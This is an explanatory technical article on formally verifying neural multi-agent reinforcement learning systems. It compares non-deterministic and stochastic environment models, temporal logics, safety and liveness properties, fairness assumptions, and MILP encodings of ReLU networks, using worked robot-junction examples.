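# Verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning with neural agents in stochastic and non-deterministic environments

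## What is being verified, and what kinds of uncertainty does it face?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in a shared environment, so the result of each agent's action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Intended applications include drone swarms, vehicle fleets and traffic management. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. The policy is usually a neural network, which is a function built from weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, with weights learned in training.

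Verification starts after training, when the networks' weights are fixed. An agent with such a network is called a neural agent. A verifier takes the networks, a mathematical model of the environment and a requirement, such as "no two robots ever collide", and tries to prove that the requirement holds. Simulation cannot replace this, because a thousand runs without a collision do not prove that other runs are free of collisions.

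Simple Spread, a small benchmark, is an example of the systems being verified. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) use it with two and with four agents, which have to cover an equal number of landmarks on a plane without colliding. Each agent can move left, right, up or down, or do nothing, so two agents have 25 joint actions at each step and four have 625.

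The agents and their environment form a closed-loop system. At each step, the environment is in some state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. Agent i receives an observation oᵢ(x), which may leave out much of the state (partial observation), and its network turns the observation into an action aᵢ. If the agent has memory, the network also reads a hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step, and outputs an updated one. The actions of all n agents form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ), the environment moves to a next state x′, and the agents observe again. Partial observation limits the agents but not the verifier, which has the whole model and can compute what each agent would observe in any state.

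### Two models of the environment

The two families of verification methods part ways at the step from x and a to x′.

A non-deterministic environment has a transition function τ that returns the set τ(x, a) of all states that may come next, with no information about which is more likely. If this set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic. A stochastic environment has a transition function P that returns a probability distribution, where P(x′ | x, a) is the probability that x′ comes next.

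*Frozen Lake*, a single-agent toy problem from the reinforcement learning library Gym, illustrates the difference. An agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. On slippery ice, it moves in the intended direction or in either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. One cell on the standard four-by-four map has holes to its left and right and safe ice above and below. The table lists what can happen there.

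| Intended move | Possible next cells (set model) | Probability of falling in (stochastic model) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | left hole, cell above, cell below | 1/3 |
| Right | right hole, cell above, cell below | 1/3 |
| Up | cell above, left hole, right hole | 2/3 |
| Down | cell below, left hole, right hole | 2/3 |

In the set model, all four moves fail the requirement "cannot fall in at the next step", and the model gives no way to rank them by danger. The stochastic model ranks them, but the ranking is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. In the newer version, Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, users can set the probability of the intended move. If a user raises it to 0.9, moving left leads into the hole with probability 0.9 and moving up with probability 0.1, so moving up becomes the safer choice. The sets in the middle column do not change.

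A path is one possible sequence of states of the closed-loop system. In the non-deterministic model, a sequence is a path if it starts in an allowed initial state and each later state belongs to the set that τ returns for the previous state and the joint action the networks compute there. Hosseini and colleagues include the agents' hidden states in the sequence, since two runs can pass through the same environment state and still diverge because the agents' memories differ. For stochastic models with finitely many states, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) defines a path as a sequence in which every step has positive probability. A stochastic model also has a measure that gives the probability of a collection of paths. Whether a requirement needs this measure depends on its temporal properties, the formal statements about what happens along a path.

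The standard stochastic model with one decision-maker is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward and discount matter for training but aren't needed to check whether a collision can happen.

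A stochastic game is the same model with several agents. Each agent has its own set of actions, the joint action sets the distribution of the next state, and each agent may have a reward of its own, so the agents can be partners or rivals. Once every agent has a fixed policy, no choices remain and the game reduces to a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the distribution of the next one. If the policies have no memory and the agents randomise independently of one another, the chain's transition probabilities are

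P(x′ | x) = Σₐ π₁(a₁ | o₁(x)) · … · πₙ(aₙ | oₙ(x)) · P(x′ | x, a),

where the sum runs over all joint actions and πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ(x)) is the probability that agent i picks aᵢ after its observation. For agents with memory the same construction works once the hidden states become part of x.

At the end of their discussion of related work, Hosseini and colleagues cite four papers on verifying multi-agent reinforcement learning with neural agents. They say the main difference is that the environment is stochastic in those papers and non-deterministic in their own systems. This is best taken as a difference in how the two groups of researchers build their models. It cannot be a difference between kinds of agents, because Hosseini and colleagues also trained their agents by reinforcement learning, with two standard algorithms (deep Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation), and only then placed them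 in set-based models. Another verifier could place the same networks in a stochastic model.

A project description by Safe and Trusted AI, a British doctoral training centre, allows either probabilistic or non-deterministic reasoning about an uncertain environment. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), argue that unpredictable environments make stochastic models necessary, both for training controllers and for reasoning about them. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a proof that covers every possible response from the environment needs no probabilities. Stochastic models are necessary when some failures are unavoidable and the requirement limits how often they occur.

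### Where the uncertainty comes from

The environment's response is only one source of uncertainty. Ice and wind belong here, and both τ and P describe them directly.

A policy can also be random. Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then draw one, so the closed-loop system is unpredictable even in a deterministic environment. Stochastic models handle this without difficulty. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) gives the rule for a single agent, in which the probability of reaching a given state is the probability that the policy picks an action times the probability that the action leads to that state, summed over all actions. The formula above extends this to several agents. A set-based verifier must either allow every action that has a positive probability, however small, or analyse a modified agent that always takes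 its most probable action, in which case the proof is about the modified agent rather than the original.

Other agents' decisions are sometimes a further source of uncertainty. If the verifier has the other agents' networks, it can compute their actions from the state, so they add no uncertainty beyond any random draws of their own. It can't do this for a human driver or a competitor's robot, because no fixed policy is available. Marzari and colleagues point out that strategic opponents change both the meaning of the verification problem and its difficulty. Assigning probabilities to an opponent's moves would assume that the opponent does not react to the policy under study, but a strategic opponent does.

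Uncertainty also arises when the analyst doesn't know the model exactly. An ordinary MDP requires exact transition probabilities, an assumption that *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) calls restrictive. In practice, analysts estimate these probabilities from data. Suppose an engineer watches 1,000 moves on the ice and counts 333 in the intended direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true probability still extends about three percentage points to either side. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that the best policy for an MDP is often highly sensitive to small changes in its probabilities. Robust MDPs therefore replace each exact distribution with a set of candidate distributions. These sets represent the analyst's uncertainty about the ice rather than extra randomness in it, and a proof has to cover every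 model they allow.

"Non-determinism" can refer to choices left open to the agents or to the environment, so readers moving between the two literatures have to check which is meant. In the MDP literature, it usually means the choice of action that the model leaves open. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification tool, uses the term this way when it describes an MDP as a combination of probabilistic and non-deterministic behaviour. The environment supplies the probabilities, and a policy resolves the non-determinism, leaving a Markov chain. In this sense, a system of neural agents with fixed policies in a stochastic environment has no non-determinism left. In the work of Hosseini and colleagues, the policies are also fixed, but the non-determinism remains because it is in the environment.

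### Why a check on the network is not enough

Mature techniques can prove facts about a neural network on its own. They take a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and prove that no input in the region leads to an unsafe output. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the well-known example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which should turn the aircraft right if an intruder approaches from the left. These proofs are appealing largely because they need no model of the environment.

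They are also proofs about a single decision. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step, meaning that small input disturbances never change its action for the worse, and still reach an unsafe state because errors compound. For example, a verifier may prove that a vehicle's network never changes the heading by more than one degree per step for any possible input, but after 90 steps the vehicle can be pointing across the road. Feedback adds to the problem because each action helps determine the next observation, so the system can drift out of the region of inputs that the verifier checked.

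With several agents, a problem can arise even within one step. Two cars may each see a free gap in the middle lane and steer into it. Each network's output is reasonable for its own observation, but together the two actions cause a crash. The crash occurs in the environment's next state, so it cannot be expressed as a property of either network alone.

Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the networks and environment together and checks properties of paths. This is demanding because the verifier needs a model of the environment, which single-decision checks do not, and the calculations grow with every step and every agent. In the table of tools that Marzari and colleagues compiled, only three are labelled "multi-step", and they found no standard benchmarks for comparing such methods.

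### Sound, complete, over-approximate

A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict on the problems it accepts. Calculating the exact set of states that the system can reach takes a lot of computation, so many methods use a larger, simpler set instead. This set, called an over-approximation, contains every reachable state and possibly some unreachable ones, so a method that uses it can be sound without being complete.

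A robot is at an unknown position x between 0 and 1, and its network outputs the movement −x. Its next position is x − x, which is 0 for every x. A method that tracks only ranges adds the position range [0, 1] to the movement range [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1] for the next position. This range contains the true position, so the method is sound. It can prove safety if positions above 1.5 are dangerous, because the range excludes them. But if positions above 0.5 are dangerous, the range includes some of them and the method returns "unknown", even though the robot is safe. The method is incomplete because it doesn't track how the movement depends on the position.

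An over-approximation proves safety when it has no point in common with the unsafe set. Under Definition 2 in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, which covers methods that compute output ranges, there is a violation exactly when the whole computed output set lies inside the unsafe set. Any violation found this way is real, but finding none is no evidence of safety. For example, if a network can output any speed from 0 to 1 and speeds above 0.9 are unsafe, there is no violation under Definition 2, because the range 0 to 1 does not lie inside the unsafe set. There is one under the survey's own Definition 1, which requires only a single bad input. The error may come from swapping the safe and unsafe sets. Containment is the right test for safety if the set holds the safe outputs, as it does in the survey's first worked example, although the surrounding text calls that set unsafe.

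The meaning of "complete" also varies. Albarghouthi uses "complete verification" for methods that solve exact constraints and "approximate verification" for those that use over-approximations, which fits the definition above. Hosseini and colleagues do the same in one part of their paper, but elsewhere they call a search procedure complete because every violation it finds is genuine, although it may also return "unknown".

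A soundness guarantee covers only the object that the verifier analysed. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) train decision trees to imitate the agents' networks and verify the trees, which are far easier to handle. When they ran the original networks in random simulations, the results deviated from the verified ones by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the trees are faithful copies, but it comes from sampling, so the proof does not extend to the networks.

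## Which properties change when probabilities are added or removed?

Two robots with fixed policies meet at a narrow junction. At each step they pass each other with probability 0.9, stay blocked with probability 0.099 or collide with probability 0.001. Passing and colliding are final. The closed-loop system is a Markov chain with three states: blocked (where it starts), passed and collided. A non-deterministic model of the same junction keeps the three outcomes but omits their probabilities.

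An engineer might want to show that the robots never collide, that they eventually pass, or that they collide with probability at most p. The first is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens, and the second is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Both make sense in either model, although the results can differ. The probability bound makes sense only in the stochastic model.

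### Writing the requirements as formulas

Verifiers write such requirements in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one path at a time. Its smallest formulas, called atoms, are facts about a single state. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues use, they are linear inequalities, such as "robot 1's position is at most 3". Temporal operators then place these facts in time:

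- ○φ means that φ holds at the next step.
- □φ means that φ holds now and at every later step.
- ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later step.
- ψ U φ ("ψ until φ") means that φ holds at some point and ψ holds at every step before it.

In LTL, "never collide" is written □¬collided, where ¬ means "not", and "eventually pass" is written ◇passed. A non-deterministic system satisfies an LTL formula only if every path from every initial state does. The usual standard for stochastic systems is weaker. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, count a program as correct if its paths satisfy the formula with probability one, or "almost surely", so paths that violate the formula may exist as long as their total probability is zero.

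Computation tree logic (CTL) adds the path quantifiers A, "on all paths", and E, "on some path". In CTL, G replaces □ and F replaces ◇, so the two requirements become AG ¬collided and AF passed. Every temporal operator has a quantifier in front of it, so CTL can describe what is still possible at a given moment. The formula AG EF passed means that from every state the system can reach, some path leads to passing. LTL has no equivalent, because an LTL formula cannot refer to the paths that branch off from the one it describes. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) uses a bounded version of CTL, in which AXᵏφ means that φ holds after k steps on all paths and EXᵏφ means that it does so on at least one.

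Probabilistic CTL (PCTL) replaces A and E with a condition on probability. The formula P≤p(◇collided) holds in a state if the probability of ever reaching a collision from that state is at most p. It is equivalent to P≥1−p(□¬collided). Formulas can also be nested. An example in Katoen's (2018) lecture course, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, requires that with probability at least 0.92 the system reaches a goal within 137 steps without first entering an illegal state, and that it then almost surely stays at the goal for the next 31 steps.

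### The junction with and without its numbers

In the non-deterministic model, "never collide" fails. The counterexample is a path that goes straight from blocked to collided.

In the stochastic model, let q be the probability that the robots ever collide, starting from blocked. Either they collide at the next step, or they stay blocked and face the same situation again, so

q = 0.001 + 0.099q, which gives q = 0.001/0.901, or about 0.11 per cent.

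Larger systems have one such equation for each state. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis first identify the states where the probability is 0 or 1, then prove that the remaining linear equations have exactly one solution. The first step is necessary because if the robots could enter a state where they are certain to stay blocked, its equation would be q = q, which every number solves. The correct value is 0, which the first step finds by checking which transitions exist.

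A limit of n steps removes the need to solve equations. Katoen gives a recurrence, which here is q₀ = 0 and qₙ₊₁ = 0.001 + 0.099qₙ. The values for one, two and three steps are 0.001, 0.001099 and about 0.001109, so nearly all of the risk at this junction falls in the first two steps.

If the collision probability rises to 0.1 and the probability of passing falls to 0.801, the set of outcomes stays the same, and so does the non-deterministic verdict, but the probability of eventually colliding rises to 0.1/0.901, about 11 per cent. In another variant, the robots cannot collide; they pass with probability 0.9 and stay blocked with probability 0.1.

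| Pass / blocked / collide | "Never collide" on all paths | Probability of ever colliding | "Eventually pass" on all paths | Probability of ever passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.099 / 0.001 | fails | 0.11% | fails | 99.89% |
| 0.801 / 0.099 / 0.1 | fails | 11.1% | fails | 88.9% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 / 0 | holds | 0% | fails | 100% |

The last row is the only one where the two models really disagree about liveness. Because collisions are impossible there, the robots can fail to pass only by staying blocked forever. The non-deterministic model allows this path, so "eventually pass" fails. Verification tools represent such a counterexample as a lasso, a finite path that ends in a loop. In the stochastic model, the probability that the robots are still blocked after n steps is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so they pass with probability one.

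A counterexample to a probability bound may need to be a set of paths rather than a single path. Suppose the collision probability at the original junction must be at most 0.00105. The path that collides at the first step has probability 0.001, which is within the bound. Adding the path that collides at the second step brings the total to 0.001099, which exceeds the bound, so the two paths together form the counterexample.

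### Safety agrees, liveness may not

The pattern in the table holds for every system with fixed policies and finitely many states, provided the non-deterministic model includes exactly the outcomes with positive probability.

A safety property holds on all paths exactly when it holds with probability one. If no path violates the property, the probability of a violation is zero. Conversely, if some path violates it, the violation happens at some step n, and nothing later can undo it. The probability that the system follows this path up to step n is the probability of the initial state times the probabilities of the n transitions. All of these are positive, so a violation has positive probability and the property does not hold with probability one.

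This argument does not hold for liveness because there is no moment at which "eventually pass" has definitely failed. A blocked robot may still pass at the next step. A path that violates the property is therefore infinite, and its probability is a product of infinitely many factors, which can be zero even if each factor is positive.

Liveness on all paths still implies liveness with probability one, but the converse can fail. The system reaches the goal with probability one exactly when a path to the goal exists from every state it can reach beforehand. Suppose this condition holds and the system has N states. From each state it can reach before the goal, the shortest path to the goal takes fewer than N steps. Let ε be the smallest probability of following one of these shortest paths, which is positive because there are finitely many states. In each stretch of N steps, the system reaches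 the goal with probability at least ε, so it misses the goal through k stretches with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. Conversely, if the system can reach a state from which no path leads to the goal, it does so with positive probability and then never reaches the goal.

At the junction, where passing is final, this condition is the CTL formula AG EF passed. It holds if collisions are impossible and fails otherwise, because no path leads from collided to passed. A verifier that can check this formula can therefore prove an almost-sure liveness property from a model without probability values, as long as every transition in the model actually has a positive probability.

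*Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) studies several processes that take turns acting on a finite set of shared states and may make random choices. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the processes to reach a set of goal states almost surely, and these conditions depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. *Concurrent Probabilistic Programs* (Hart and Sharir, 1985) analyses the worst-case probability of termination and characterises when it equals one.

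Research then moved from termination to temporal formulas in general, a problem called qualitative model checking. *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (Vardi, 1985) is the early reference. Its general method took triply exponential time, according to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, who add that Vardi later found an error in a proposed shortcut. *Probabilistic verification* (Pnueli and Zuck, 1993) gave a decision procedure for a restricted temporal logic. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis then determined the complexity for full LTL. Checking that a formula holds with probability one on a Markov chain takes time linear in the size of the chain and exponential in the length of the formula, and is in the same complexity class as ordinary LTL checking. If the model still contains open choices, the time becomes doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Fixing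 the agents' policies can therefore make the check much faster, provided that the environment leaves no choices open either.

Their algorithm for Markov chains removes the temporal operators from a formula one by one. For ◇passed at the original junction, it splits the blocked state into two copies, one for runs that will pass and one for runs that will not. The transition probabilities in each copy are conditional on that outcome. In the copy for runs that will pass, the probability of passing at the next step rises from 0.9 to 0.901, and the probability of staying blocked remains 0.099. A new atom marks the states where ◇passed is true and can replace ◇passed in a longer formula. Once no temporal operators remain, the algorithm adds up the initial probabilities of the states that satisfy the remaining formula. Each removal can double the number of states, which explains the exponential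 running time. Which copies exist depends only on which transitions are possible, so the algorithm can check whether a formula holds with probability one without calculating any probabilities.

### Fairness assumptions

Most engineers would not consider "blocked forever" a serious objection to the junction without collisions, and a fairness assumption rules it out. One common version assumes that if the system visits a state infinitely often, each outcome listed for that state also occurs infinitely often. The verifier then checks the property only on paths that meet this condition. A path that stays blocked forever visits the blocked state infinitely often without ever passing, so the verifier excludes it and "eventually pass" holds.

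The fairness assumption is harmless in a finite Markov chain. An outcome with probability p > 0 fails to occur in k visits with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows, so the unfair paths have total probability zero. A liveness property proved under fairness therefore holds with probability one, whatever the positive probabilities are. Fairness also doesn't rule out real failures. When collisions are possible, the path from blocked to collided is fair, so "eventually pass" still fails.

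This version of fairness is strong enough to prove that a goal is reached, but not to prove every liveness property. Suppose a fair coin decides at each meeting whether the left or the right robot goes first. The sequence left, right, left will almost surely occur at some point. But the repeating sequence left, left, right, right never contains it, and still satisfies the fairness condition because every possible pair of consecutive outcomes occurs infinitely often. Proving that left, right, left eventually occurs therefore requires a stronger condition about sequences of outcomes.

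Papers on concurrent programs often use "fairness" in a different sense. Hart and colleagues assume a fair schedule, in which every process keeps getting turns. Without this assumption, the schedule could stop giving a process turns and prevent termination, whatever the random outcomes. When all agents act at every step, as the robots do here, there is no schedule, and the fairness assumption is about the environment's responses.

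In practice, this approach lets verifiers reuse software built for systems without probabilities. Esparza, Gaiser and Kiefer prove almost-sure termination of probabilistic programs by repeatedly calling model checkers and termination provers for ordinary programs. The reasoning is the same as with fairness. If every path in a set of probability one reaches the goal, the system almost surely reaches the goal.

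The fairness assumption needs justification, however, and it may not hold for neural agents. If both robots run the same deterministic network at a symmetrical junction, each may wait whenever the other waits, so that they block each other forever. Assuming fairness would then exclude the failure that the engineer needs to find. The stochastic model can also hide this failure. An engineer who observes that one meeting in ten begins with a block might enter 0.1 as the probability of staying blocked at each step. The model then gives a probability of 1 that the robots eventually pass. If the networks mirror each other in those blocked meetings, the robots stay blocked forever, and the true probability is 0.9.

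### Continuous states

With continuous states, an all-paths safety proof still implies safety with probability one, but the converse no longer holds. Suppose a robot stops at a position drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and hits a thin wire if it stops at exactly 0.5. A path to the wire exists, so "never hit the wire" does not hold on all paths. It does hold with probability one, because the probability of stopping at exactly 0.5 is zero. The finite proof relied on multiplying positive probabilities, but here each individual outcome has probability zero. If a post covering positions 0.49 to 0.51 replaces the wire, the probability of a hit is 0.02, so the property holds neither on all paths nor with probability one.

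Almost-sure liveness changes more. In an infinite system, the probability of reaching the goal can shrink from step to step without ever becoming zero, so no smallest ε need exist. Let the robots pass with probability 1/4 at their first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. Passing is always possible. But the probability that every attempt fails is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) … = 1/2,

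so the robots pass with a probability of only one half. Someone who looked only at the possible transitions, or who assumed fairness, would wrongly conclude that they almost surely pass. Neural agents with memory could produce such behaviour even at a junction with three physical situations. Their hidden states are vectors of real numbers, and each failed attempt can push a network's output further towards waiting.

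Infinite state spaces also limit what any algorithm can decide. Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every property of the form AF α ("on all paths, α eventually holds") for neural agents with real-valued states, even in a deterministic environment. Their proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the state of the system. Two real numbers store the tape contents to the left and right of the machine's head, and piecewise-linear functions carry out its steps. The system eventually reaches the accepting state exactly when the machine halts, which no algorithm can decide for all machines.

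### From all paths to every distribution

Suppose a verifier has proved that an LTL formula holds on all paths of a non-deterministic model with transition function τ. The formula then holds with probability one in any stochastic environment that starts in one of the model's allowed initial states and, for each state x and joint action a, assigns probability one to the set τ(x, a). At each step, such an environment has probability zero of producing an outcome outside this set. A run has countably many steps, so the probability that this ever happens is also zero. The run is therefore almost surely a path of the non-deterministic model, and every such path satisfies the formula.

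The argument doesn't require a fixed distribution. The distribution can change over time and depend on the entire history, and successive outcomes can be correlated. The argument also holds in continuous spaces, and for liveness as well as safety. For the junction without collisions, one proof of "never collide" covers passing probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and an environment that switches between them depending on what the robots have done.

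Much less follows from a failed proof. When "never collide" fails at the junction, the collision probability could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the transition probabilities. It can be 0 because the non-deterministic model may list an outcome that never occurs. For the same reason, CTL formulas with the quantifier E do not carry over automatically. A proof of EF passed shows that the model contains a path to passing, but the real environment may give that path probability zero. AG EF passed has the same problem, so the almost-sure liveness result above needed positive probabilities for all listed transitions.

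A proof transfers to a stochastic environment only if the modelled set of next states contains every outcome that can occur. In the systems of Akintunde and colleagues, this set is finite. A proof for wind gusts of −1, 0 and 1 metres per second holds for every distribution over those three values, but does not cover a gust of 0.5. Hosseini and colleagues describe the set by linear inequalities, so it can include the whole interval from −1 to 1. They note that linear approximations can represent non-linear systems to any desired precision. However, even a close approximation may leave out some true outcomes. No bounded set can contain every value of unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise.

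Some models give probabilities for some events and only list the possible outcomes of others. For example, the junction may be dry or icy at each step, with no probabilities for the weather. The original probabilities apply on dry steps, and the more dangerous ones apply on icy steps. The collision probability is 0.11 per cent if every step is dry, about 1.2 per cent if only the first is dry, and 11.1 per cent if every step is icy. A proof of P≤p(◇collided) has to cover every possible sequence of weather, so only a bound of at least 11.1 per cent can hold.

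Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) warn in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* that the interplay between non-deterministic and probabilistic behaviour can give unexpected results. Modellers therefore need to be careful about who or what can react to which information. Suppose a robot turns left or right with probability 1/2 each, and an obstacle may be on either side. If the model fixes the obstacle's position before the random draw, the worst-case collision probability is 1/2. If the model fixes it afterwards, the worst case is 1, because the obstacle can always be on the side the robot has chosen.

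### Risk over time

Even a small risk accumulates if it stays constant at every step. If robots collide with probability 0.001 at each step, the probability of at least one collision within n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 9.5 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000, and it approaches 100 per cent as n grows. To keep this probability below 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, the risk per step must be at most about 0.00001.

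The original junction avoids this because passing ends the exposure. The robots spend about 1.11 steps there on average, so the total risk is only slightly more than the risk per step. If they return to the junction after every successful pass, the total grows again, to about 10.5 per cent over 100 crossings. Without a time limit, a collision becomes certain, by the same argument that proved "eventually pass" for finite systems, because a path to a collision exists from every state. A finite system can keep its lifetime collision probability below one only if it can reach states from which no collision is possible. For robots that operate indefinitely on a risky site, a useful requirement must include a time limit, as in P≤0.1(◇≤100 collided), which limits the collision probability over 100 steps to 10 per cent.

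Time limits also remove the disagreement about liveness. "Pass within five steps" is a bounded property, and a finite path violates it if the robots stay blocked five times in a row. At the junction without collisions, this has probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The property therefore holds neither on every path nor with probability one. Assuming fairness does not help, because fairness does not limit how long an outcome may take to occur. A verifier can prove only that the robots meet the deadline with probability 0.99999, and it needs the values of the probabilities to do so.

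## How are neural agents checked against every possible environment response?

A time limit also makes exact verification possible in a non-deterministic environment, even when the state consists of real numbers. In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first sound and complete method for verifying a neural agent whose environment can respond in several ways. The method encodes whether the system can break the requirement within k steps as a list of linear constraints, and a standard solver checks whether they can all be satisfied.

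The agent has no memory. Its network consists of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The environment consists of b transition functions t₁, …, t_b, so each state and action has b possible successors. Each function must be piecewise linear, which means that it is linear within each of several regions that make up the state space. Linear inequalities describe the initial states, of which there may be infinitely many.

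The paper describes one agent and leaves teams to future work. However, its definition of a policy allows piecewise-linear combinations of several networks, so a team of memoryless ReLU agents with fixed policies fits the model if we treat their joint action as the action of a single agent. The drawback is that the constraints for each step must then include every agent's network.

Requirements are written in bounded CTL, which combines linear inequalities about the state using "and", "or" and the operators AXᵏ and EXᵏ from the previous section. The bounded safety requirement AGᵏ safe is short for AX¹ safe ∧ … ∧ AXᵏ safe.

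### From a neuron to linear constraints

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is feasible if some assignment of values satisfies every constraint. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, but the function max(0, z) is not. The "big-M" method replaces it with four constraints and a binary variable δ, which works like a switch. If z lies between known bounds l and u, then x = ReLU(z) exactly when δ can take the value 0 or 1 such that

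- x ≥ 0
- x ≥ z
- x ≤ u·δ
- x ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

For an input z between −1 and 2, the last two constraints become x ≤ 2δ and x ≤ z + 1 − δ. If δ = 1, they require x ≤ 2 and x ≤ z. Together with x ≥ z and x ≥ 0, this gives x = z and z ≥ 0. If δ = 0, x ≤ 2δ becomes x ≤ 0, which together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z gives x = 0 and z ≤ 0. An input of 1.5 therefore forces δ = 1 and x = 1.5, and an input of −0.5 forces δ = 0 and x = 0.

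The bounds l and u strongly affect the running time. A solver usually begins by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the constraints into an ordinary linear program that is much easier to solve. When z = 0, the true output is 0, but this relaxed version allows any output up to 2/3 with the bounds −1 and 2, and up to about 6.7 with the looser bounds −10 and 20. The solver eliminates these false solutions by trying δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, and looser bounds generally require more of these splits.

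### From one step to many

Suppose a robot starts at a position x between −1 and 2, and its network outputs a = ReLU(x). The robot moves left by a, and the wind then pushes it right by either 0 or 0.5, so its next position y is either x − a or x − a + 0.5. For each wind response i, the verifier writes a set of constraints Cᵢ(x, y) that combines the network's constraints with the equation for y. Each set describes one complete step of the closed loop under that response.

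The verifier negates the requirement and searches for an initial state that satisfies the negation. Take the requirement AX(y < 0.4), "the robot is below 0.4 after one step, whatever the wind does". Its negation is EX(y ≥ 0.4), which holds if at least one wind response leads to y ≥ 0.4. To encode the choice of response, the program has one switch for each response. The switches must add up to 1, and switching on response i activates Cᵢ(x, y). This program is feasible because x = 1 with the stronger wind leads to y = 0.5, which is a counterexample to the requirement. If the limit is 0.6, the program is infeasible because a is never less than x, so y is at most 0.5. This proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many starting positions.

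To encode a condition on all successors, the program needs a copy of the successor variables for each one, instead of a choice between successors. For example, to prove EX(y < 0.2), "some wind leaves the robot below 0.2", the verifier searches for a state where both successors are at least 0.2. The program therefore contains two successor variables, y₁ and y₂, each with its own constraints. Since y₁ = x − a is never above 0, it cannot be at least 0.2, so the program is infeasible and the requirement holds.

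The difference in size becomes large over several steps. With three responses and a depth of six, a chain of choices needs 3 × 6 = 18 sets of step constraints. Copies need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 = 1,092 sets, because each successor has three successors of its own. Safety requirements need only the choices, because negating the requirement turns "on all paths" into "on some path".

Negation is also why the logic allows only strict inequalities, such as y < 0.4. Negating a strict inequality gives a non-strict one, which is the only kind MILP solvers accept.

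Akintunde and colleagues prove that the program is feasible exactly when the requirement fails, so the method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. But their solver, Gurobi, uses floating-point numbers and accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, so a result very close to the boundary of the unsafe region is worth checking separately.

### One large program or many small ones

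The encoding above, called monolithic in the paper, leaves every choice to the solver. The compositional encoding creates a separate program for each sequence of responses. The robot in the wind would need two programs for one step and four for two steps. With three possible responses at each step, a safety requirement at depth k needs 3ᵏ programs. If any program is feasible, the requirement fails and the search can stop. To prove the requirement, the solver must show that every program is infeasible. The programs are independent, so several processes can solve them in parallel.

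The separate programs can be almost as large as the single program. In the aircraft experiment described below, the single program at depth 6 has 17,951 variables, and the largest separate program has 17,933. The difference of 18 matches three response switches for each of six steps. The separate programs are easier to solve mainly because each has a fixed sequence of responses, which gives the verifier narrower bounds on later states.

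### Why there has to be a time limit

In the 2021 journal version, Akintunde and colleagues give the full construction for the Turing-machine proof that no algorithm can decide AF α for these systems. The tape symbols are 0, 1 and 2. The construction encodes each side of the tape as a decimal number whose first digit is the symbol nearest the head, and a separate variable holds the symbol under the head.

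Suppose the left tape is 0.1, the right tape is 0.21, and the machine writes a 2 and moves right. The new left tape is (2 + 0.1)/10 = 0.21. The head now reads the first digit of the old right tape, 2, and the new right tape is 10 × 0.21 − 2 = 0.1.

To read a digit, the system has to round a number such as 2.1 down to 2. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce the jumps of rounding for every input. With these three symbols, however, the number always lies between 0 and 0.3, 1 and 1.3, or 2 and 2.3. The network only has to round correctly in those ranges, and its output can rise from one whole number to the next in the gaps between them.

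The system in this proof has one initial state and a deterministic environment, so it has only one path. A property therefore holds on all paths exactly when it holds on some path, so the proof also shows that no algorithm can decide whether an unsafe state is ever reachable.

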